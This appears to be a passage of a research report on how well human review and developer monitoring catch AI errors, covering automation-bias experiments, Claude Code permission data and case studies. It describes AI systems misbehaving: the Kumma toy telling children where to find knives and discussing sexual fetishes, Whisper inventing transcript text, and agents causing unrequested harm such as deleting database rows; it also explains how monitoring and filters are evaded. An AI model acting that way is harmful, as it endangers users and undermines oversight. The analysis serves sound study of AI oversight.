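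Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI recommended only White applicants for a high-status job, participants favoured White applicants about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White applicants, they favoured non-White applicants about as often. When the AI had a moderate bias, based on how real models ranked CVs, there was no statistically significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

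Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and nobody's job depended on the result, so professional recruiters might do better. But because the four applicants were equally qualified, even a recruiter who carefully compared each recommendation with the CV would have found nothing to correct. The professor's scheduling agent in Baum and colleagues' example had the same problem. Somebody has to compare the selection rates of different groups across many decisions, and an instruction to review each output doesn't require that.

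### Checking legal citations

Evidence from law comes from court records and surveys, which are less useful than experiments for estimating how often reviewers catch errors. Invented citations should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer only has to look up the case. Yet in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year even though courts punish lawyers for them. The count omits fabrications caught before filing, but it suggests that some people skip even a simple check.

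*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. This may be because more careful students find more fabrications. But if encountering fabrications makes people more careful, an employer could safely give staff that experience by planting fabricated citations in training exercises.

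Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5, running as an agent, found 84.4% of them. It also raised many false alarms, so a person would still have to check each passage it flagged.

### What makes automation bias worse or better

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error in automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the doctors and caseworkers did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't alert them, as when a landlord's employee never sees the gas leak ranked 140th. The experiments above mostly measured errors of commission, so their catch rates may overstate how often people would notice that a summary left something out.

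**Time and effort.** *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase reliance on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when correcting took extra effort. An integrator can apply this finding, for example, by not requiring reviewers to explain a rejection in writing if they can approve with one click.

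**How often the AI is wrong.** People rely more on a system they have seen perform well, according to the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Reviewers of a very accurate model may therefore be the least prepared for its rare errors. Rare errors also make testing harder. If an office plants errors in half of its test drafts, reviewers will meet 30 errors in 60 drafts. At a more realistic error rate of 2%, they would have to review 1,500 drafts to meet as many. The smaller test is likely to overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they will soon learn to expect errors.

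The evidence doesn't clearly favour having people form their own view before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. Having people answer first does let an employer count how often they give up a right answer for a wrong one. It suits diagnoses better than case notes, because reviewers would have to write the note themselves to have an answer of their own to record.

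**Training.** The doctors in Pakistan made more errors after wrong advice despite 20 hours of training. Earlier research found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened CVs. Those participants' choices were up to 13% less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The EU's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias is reasonable, but awareness alone probably won't do much to prevent it.

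**Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different studies. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI's predictions. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. An explanation can help if it lets the reviewer check something, but the dermatologists did check the sources and were most easily misled when a source seemed to support the wrong answer.

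**Accountability and trust.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong, but trust helped when the answer was right. Making all reviewers more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

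Small details of presentation can also matter. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports on an experiment with ASHAs, community health workers in India. In relatively clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice. With one version, called Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of the correct advice and only 9.1% of the incorrect advice. The reduction in overreliance was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), so the label can't be relied on to have the same effect elsewhere.

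### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm even when people follow them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that people be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

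Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a person who approves everything. Letting people override a system helps only if they override it in the right cases, and often they don't. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

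The second claim follows from the first, because a rule requiring review makes it easier to adopt a bad system if review doesn't work but everyone assumes it does. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green thinks it should have examined more closely whether the scores were good enough to use at all. When something goes wrong, a rule requiring review also directs blame at the person who approved the output, although their managers chose the system and set the caseload.

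Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how workers responded to errors in real decisions. They found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even for high scores that they could override only with a supervisor's approval.

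Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the researchers compared them with what the tool should have calculated, not with what later happened to the children. Still, the workers were doing their normal jobs, which makes this study more relevant to an office than an online experiment would be. They had also heard the call and could consult the family's records, and both could reveal that a score was misleading.

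*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) offers some further support from a real recruitment platform. Human recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's lists, and more deliberation made them fairer still. But these recruiters searched the CV database themselves, so the comparison is better evidence for involving people in recruitment than for having them check an AI's list afterwards.

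Green cited the Allegheny study as an exception, and the disagreement between them may be smaller than it looks. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has nothing to check it against when deciding, whereas a call worker can compare a score with the call, and a social worker can compare a summary with the recording. Green's evidence therefore applies less directly to summaries and drafts, which make up a lot of what people now ask language models to produce. Green's second claim seems right wherever nobody has tested the review, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require a test.

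### What belongs in a general instruction

A developer could include several of these findings in its instructions without knowing how its model will be used. Wrong advice misled doctors, caseworkers and community health workers, so it's reasonable to assume it will mislead other reviewers too. The developer could write: "Expect qualified reviewers to miss many of the model's errors. Do not treat review as a safeguard until you have measured how many they catch."

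Developers can also give fairly general advice about who should review. They could ask for someone who is better at the task than the model, or who has information the model lacks, for example because they were present at the conversation. For predictions, they could require the deployer to compare the model's output with what later happens, since a reviewer can't verify a prediction when it is made. They could also require that rejecting an output take no more effort than approving it, and that someone look for patterns across decisions.

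Dividing the work differently is promising but less certain. In most experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the final choice. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was also exploratory. A developer could suggest that deployers try this. For case notes, the model could write the summary while the social worker separately lists the three facts the summary must include.

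The deployer has to supply the catch rate, because no default figure would be safe across the range in these studies. The dermatologists reached the right answer in about 34% of the decisions where the AI was wrong. The health workers rejected about 41% of incorrect advice overall, but 91% with one version of the chatbot. How much time reviewers need, whether they or the machine should judge first, and how much explanations help also seem to depend on the task. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

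A deployer's trial should also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject or change for the worse. Suppose a model makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 12 of them but introduce 15 new errors of similar seriousness. The reviewed work contains 23 errors, three more than without review. The deployer would do better to limit review to cases where its staff have information that the model lacks, and then run the trial again.

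## What developers learned from actual use

OpenAI once tried to review each use of its models before it reached the public. In June 2020 it began giving outside programmers access to GPT-3, then its main language model, through an API, which let their software send requests to the model. OpenAI reviewed the products they built and set requirements for particular kinds of product. By the end of 2022 it had dropped this approach and was monitoring what customers did instead. Anthropic also relies heavily on monitoring.

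### OpenAI's review of each application

The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies of February 2023 lists the main steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenAI adds detailed case-by-case requirements |
| November 2021 | It adds rules on content and revises its lists of uses that it almost always approves or doesn't allow |
| June 2022 | It groups the requirements by category of application |
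| 25 October 2022 | Customers no longer have to wait for approval after submitting a product for review |
| 9 November 2022 | Customers no longer have to register products, and OpenAI monitors for violations instead |
| February 2023 | OpenAI merges its rules on uses and content into one policy |

Some of the early entries are very specific. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and in August it added information on code generation. In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article writing.

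An OpenAI registration form apparently dates from the two weeks between the October and November changes, because it allowed customers to launch without waiting for a reply. Customers described their product in about two sentences and linked to a screen recording of less than two minutes. The recording was supposed to show what the product did, which models it used, who it was for and any safety features they wanted to point out. Customers also confirmed that they complied with the use case policy and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user.

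This let OpenAI's staff distinguish a chatbot for patients from a tool for advertising copy. They could see an "approve" button if the product had one, but they could not learn from a two-minute video how many cases an employee would have to approve in an hour.

OpenAI said it expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively and to reduce "up-front friction" for developers, according to the notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum. The number of customers was probably another reason. OpenAI had already ended its waiting list by March 2022, so people in supported countries could sign up quickly. If developers had submitted 1,000 products a week and each review had taken half an hour, OpenAI would have needed about 13 full-time reviewers, plus more to review changes to existing products. Three weeks after ending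 registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose users have no product to register and can invent a new use during a conversation.

The programmer who started the forum thread asked whether OpenAI now allowed products that require users to supply their own access keys. Another replied that the question had come up before and still had no definitive answer. OpenAI gave up an obvious occasion to answer such questions when it ended registration, though the review had evidently not settled this one.

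### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company found while it was still reviewing applications. OpenAI had designed its guidelines and detection systems around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. These two uses had been less prominent in OpenAI's initial risk assessments than influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion.

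Some of OpenAI's precautions also turned out to target the wrong thing. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs then showed that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. Oversight instructions written in 2020 would have included the length limit, which seemed plausible but inconvenienced honest customers and prevented little harm.

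OpenAI also acknowledged that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. When a developer has not foreseen a use, staff must first decide whether the company objects, which delays the response even if they can see what is happening.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Anthropic can count how often people approve, refuse or interrupt because these approvals happen inside its own product.

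Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers had Claude classify the data because privacy constraints prevented them from inspecting it by hand.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving individual actions to watching for moments when they need to step in.

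People's reasons for interrupting Claude only partly support that interpretation. Most commonly, they were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by responding to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Such interruptions keep a project on course, but it is unclear how many prevented harm.

In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are probably too high. When the researchers checked a sample of Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

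Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people had to approve only those, they would review about eight of every 1,000 actions. This rule is appealing for a developer that doesn't know how its agent will be used, but a reversible action can still harm someone before anyone reverses it. Also, nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it, so the share of irreversible actions may be much higher in a hospital or a bank.

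Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Like other trained behaviour, this should carry over to uses nobody listed in advance, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### What an approval is worth

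Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. To find out how people respond to a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

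Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, if people had behaved as they did in the study.

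The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. People may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

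A rule that people must approve every action sends all dangerous actions to a reviewer, so *t* in the earlier formula is 1. In this experiment, however, *c*, the share of those actions that reviewers caught, was only 0.136. A narrower rule that sent people far fewer commands, but still 80% of the dangerous ones, would do as well if people caught 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, which is about what the testers managed early in a session. It would do better if seeing fewer prompts made people attentive enough to catch more than that.

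Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

In its February study, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well, at least for programming. Anthropic's alternative is less tested, since it counted interruptions but did not measure how many harmful actions people catch by watching. Effective monitoring would also be harder for an inspector to check than approval of each action.

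Asking people about larger decisions may work better than asking them about each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan is somewhat like the agenda that Baum and colleagues want people to set before an agent acts. Users evidently consider the plans, but they may reject many because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

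Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its usage policy exempts equipment from independent safety limits if an operator approves every command, but the company's own findings also weaken the case for that exemption. Machine operators may be more careful than paid testers, but their attention could also decline after 50 uneventful approvals.

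### From detection to a new rule

Monitoring can help developers prepare for uses they did not originally foresee. When a developer notices unfamiliar activity, it investigates, decides whether to allow the use, and changes its rules or detection systems so that it can respond faster next time. Anthropic's 2026 policy revision followed this pattern for deceptive campaigns.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of them, state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. When Anthropic announced its new usage policy on 8 October, it said that it already prohibited this activity, but in rules scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new policy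 combines those rules in a section on deceptive campaigns, which specifically prohibits planting content on supposedly independent websites to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

The new text took effect on 12 November, about 11 months after the start of the period the threat report covers. Anthropic could act in the meantime because its broader rules already applied. Kaplow's analysis supports this order, with a broad standard first and a specific rule once the same use keeps appearing.

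A specific rule mainly helps customers who want to comply. A marketing agency might not have realised that a network of apparently unrelated review sites counts as deception, and now it can check the rule. People who were already hiding their activity will probably ignore the new wording, so the improvements to detection matter more for stopping them.

Usage data can also reveal legitimate uses. In the API sample, Anthropic found agents that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, retrieved patients' medical records and responded to fire emergencies. Some of these may have been simulations. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment, published eight months later, may now cover an agent that moves dangerous chemicals. But the analysis excluded groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so it could miss a new and dangerous use until more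 customers adopt it.

### Bans and a late discovery

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In that last period, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. That rate is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because the number of appeals was less than 4% of the number of bans.

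These totals don't show which rules people broke. They can include breaches of the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, so someone who signed up from an unsupported country may count the same as a fraudster. The figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but not that it enforces any particular rule.

Detection can also be slow. AkiraBot is a spam tool that promotes dubious search-optimisation services to small and medium-sized websites. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write a different message for each site, which probably helped it get past filters that block identical messages. AkiraBot reached more than 80,000 sites in four months without OpenAI noticing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. OpenAI revoked the spammers' account after SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security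 company, reported the activity.

OpenAI had known since at least 2022 that people used its models for spam, but it still missed this case. Each message may have looked like ordinary marketing. The clearer signs were the volume, averaging roughly 670 sites a day, and where the messages ended up. OpenAI could in principle see the volume, but an honest marketing company might also generate thousands of messages.

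Outsiders could discover AkiraBot because its messages arrived on other people's websites. A failure of human review is often less visible. If a social worker approves a false statement without reading it, the statement goes into a confidential file, and the resident may never see it.

### What monitoring cannot see

A developer's logs can look the same whether a lender's loan officer reads every file and changes one recommendation in 20 or the lender's software sends out the model's decisions immediately. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent appears to work alone, there may be "human review downstream that we cannot observe". Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, and it can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place.

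The developer also has to infer a user's purpose from what they type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which some users revealed that they were scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. More careful criminals can use someone else's identity. In one case in Anthropic's threat report, attackers stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, their requests would have come from a legitimate customer's account.

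Privacy commitments limit inspection further. A 2023 OpenAI contract allows the company to use business customers' content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies. This permits some monitoring, but OpenAI may not keep the data for long. In March 2023 it introduced a 30-day retention period for API data, with stricter options for some customers, according to *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. A slight gender bias that becomes apparent only across six months of case notes would be hard to find in 30 days of data. These limits do serve a good purpose, since residents in Newcastle would reasonably object if a developer's staff routinely read their conversations with social workers.

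Users can also move to another model. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused when a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort appeared to include AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about this only because the user came back for help with the reports. When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer can't see their requests, so it depends on customers, researchers and victims to report what has happened.

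### Whether developers check that review happens

No developer appears to have published a case of penalising a customer for skipping human review, or a check of whether customers' reviewers were qualified. Anthropic's threat report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using Claude's outputs without permission to train another model). A lender that sends out refusals without reading them doesn't fit any of these. Developers may have enforced the requirement privately, for example by warning some customers, but customers have no public example that would lead them to expect a check.

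Anthropic could already throttle, suspend or terminate an account, and Rijo notes that its new policy also allows warnings and limits on access. These additions are more suitable for a hospital with a poor review procedure, which could receive a warning and fix the problem, whereas a sudden suspension might disrupt patients' care.

Developers have also brought back advance approval for a few uses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that provide access to its models. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. Approving a customer is different from checking its reviewers, but these measures show that a large developer can examine some customers individually. It could also examine those who use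 its model in asylum decisions, for example, even if it could not examine every landlord who uses it.

Such a check could start with the customer's records. Suppose a benefits agency's trial found harmful errors in 2% of the model's recommendations. The agency then reports that its staff reviewed 5,000 recommendations and changed none. They should have encountered about 100 errors, so they are probably approving recommendations without checking them properly. The developer could ask for an explanation without reading any cases. But if customers knew that the developer looked only at the number of changes, some might make trivial edits to satisfy it.

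A test with planted errors, like the one Anthropic ran with its paid testers, would be harder to pass that way. An integrator could plant errors in draft letters or case notes, remove them all before the documents go out, and tell the developer only what share of them reviewers caught.

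## Case reports

Case reports can't show how often oversight instructions fail, because journalists, consumer groups and courts mostly examine products that have gone wrong. A hospital where doctors catch every transcription error doesn't make the news. The Garcia and Raine lawsuits and the AkiraBot spam campaign have the same limitation.

Four further cases differ in who wrote the instruction and how far it was passed on. The questions for each case are whether the developer foresaw the use, whether anyone gave an instruction, whether it reached the people concerned, whether they followed it, and whether following it would have been enough.

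### Whisper in medical transcription

OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model, in September 2022. In the model card, it warned that Whisper can produce text that nobody spoke, and recommended "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It also strongly encouraged users to evaluate the model in their own setting before deploying it. The card was better than most of those in the audits because it described a specific failure and included a simple conditional instruction. But the model's MIT licence included neither the warning nor the recommendations.

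Koenecke and colleagues (2024) measured Whisper's hallucinations on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), roughly 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these hallucinations, 38% (about 38 per 10,000 clips) were explicitly harmful, such as those that described violence or implied false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, which are probably common when a patient is ill or upset.

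Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press (AP) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024), and heard of much higher rates. One interviewee, at the University of Michigan, had found made-up text in 80% of the transcripts he inspected. This may be compatible with the 1% figure, because a long recording has many chances for an error. If each short clip has a 1% chance of containing made-up text, and the errors are independent, a recording as long as 160 clips has an 80% chance of containing at least one error.

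Nabla built its note-taking tool for doctors on Whisper. By October 2024 doctors had used the tool for an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla told the AP that it knew Whisper could invent text and that doctors had to edit and approve the notes. But Burke and Schellmann reported that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". A doctor who doubted a sentence therefore couldn't check it against the recording.

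*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes a technical fix, suggests that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text that Whisper invents during speech. That seems plausible for a sentence about a murder in the notes of a routine check-up, but less so for an invented symptom, particularly if the doctor reads the note after seeing several more patients. Nabla had a legitimate privacy reason to delete the recordings, but it could have kept each one until the doctor signed the note.

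Whether Nabla ignored OpenAI's advice is debatable. Medicine is a high-risk domain on any ordinary reading, but Nabla could reply that its tool only drafts notes and the doctor makes the decisions. That argument resembles the exclusion for internal summaries in Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's phrase "decision-making contexts" could be read to include or exclude such a tool.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem, mostly for recordings without speech, which are easier to study because the correct transcript is empty. In one 2025 test, Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the same version's internal signals and cut the rate from about 87% to 27% on a different set of recordings (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). *Calm-Whisper*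 reports a reduction of more than 80% without worsening speech recognition.

These fixes help only the integrators who install them. OpenAI began selling newer transcription models in March 2025, but it can't recall the copies of Whisper that others have downloaded. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes Whisper as still very widely used in September 2026. It also notes that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so Whisper's faults may spread to products whose makers never read its model card. Newcastle City Council's note-taking tool still had Whisper as a fallback in December 2025.

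Strictly following OpenAI's advice would have kept these errors out of medical records, but also denied doctors a tool that many found useful. The advice to test first was more practical. A hospital that tried Whisper on 500 of its own recordings, including some with long silences, would very likely have found invented text, and so had a reason to insist on keeping the audio.

### The Kumma teddy bear

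Kumma is a talking teddy bear from the toy maker FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other models. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of Kumma and other AI toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma told the testers where in a home to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The toys' safeguards generally weakened in longer conversations, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

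The results show that an ordinary owner could reach this content without technical skill. They don't show how often a child would hear it, because the testers were adults looking for weaknesses.

OpenAI had foreseen that children might use products built on its models. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual or violent content, and its 2023 business terms barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent. It had also announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel in June 2025. Anthropic also allows products for minors, but it requires organisations to follow additional guidelines if their products let minors interact directly with its models.

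OpenAI's rules for minors assigned nobody to check the output, so they were not oversight instructions. Human review would hardly have worked, because a toy answers within seconds and parents like it partly for letting a child play alone. The protection therefore had to be a built-in control, such as a filter that checks each reply before the toy speaks.

A general filter would probably have caught the sexual content. Instructions for lighting a match are harder to filter, because they are harmless for an adult with a gas stove and dangerous for a four-year-old. FoloToy knew that children would be listening and could have set a stricter limit. It also needed to test long conversations, because a five-minute trial would have missed a failure that appears after ten minutes.

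OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, and FoloToy withdrew its AI toys and began a safety audit. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was on sale again before the end of November, after what FoloToy described as a week of review and testing. The news site Futurism reported that the bear's settings now offered a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. The suspension shows that OpenAI will act against an integrator, but OpenAI acted after outsiders had bought the toy and published its responses.

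A ban on harmful content specifies a result but not how to achieve it. FoloToy could therefore have done some testing, believed in good faith that it was complying, and still sold the same bear. An instruction to have a tester play a young child in hour-long conversations would have been more useful, and OpenAI could have written it for every maker of children's products without knowing about FoloToy's bear.

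### Draft One and police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses an OpenAI model to draft the police report. OpenAI's October 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including law enforcement, but didn't describe the review, which Axon designed itself.

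A draft contains bracketed prompts where the officer must add or delete information, and the officer must sign to confirm that the finished report is accurate. Police departments can also turn on controls that require officers to change a minimum share of the text, restrict the software to certain types of incident, or insert obviously wrong sentences that officers must remove before submitting the report.

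Axon built these controls into the software, so they reach every officer who uses it and avoid the losses that occur when one company has to pass a document to the next. The conditions for review are also better than they were at Nabla, because the officer was at the scene and the department normally keeps the footage.

Some of the controls test less than they appear to. Removing an absurd sentence shows that an officer looked at the page, but not that they compared it with the footage. A minimum amount of editing is also easy to meet. If a department requires changes to 10% of a 400-word draft, an officer can reach the required 40 words by filling in five prompts with eight words each, without correcting any errors.

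In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police that they would not accept reports written with AI, because an officer who missed an error would be certifying a false statement. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. That December, the American Civil Liberties Union also objected that officers may see or feel things the camera doesn't record, and that reading the AI's version first could alter what they remember. The experiments in which people saw the machine's answer before forming their own raised the same concern.

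The strongest criticism is about record-keeping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF also found that departments could not easily list all the reports written with the software.

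Because Axon deleted the first drafts, a defence lawyer may be unable to tell whether a false statement in a Draft One report was invented by the model or added by the officer. Police don't usually keep early versions of reports they type themselves either, but everyone knows the officer wrote every sentence of those. Comparing the first draft with the signed report is also the easiest way to learn what officers correct, and without the drafts a department lacks the data it would need to estimate the catch rate.

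Since January 2026, California has required police who use AI to write reports to disclose it, keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and maintain an audit trail. A supervisor could use the drafts to find officers who never edit them, though the law doesn't make officers read more carefully.

There is little evidence on the review itself. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, which found that the software didn't make report writing faster. Officers may have spent the time they saved on checking the drafts, or the drafts may not have saved any time. The trial measured speed, so it can't show how many errors officers caught.

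### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about who should decide what human control certain uses of AI require. Both sides had foreseen those uses and discussed them for months. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

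The department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department deployed it.

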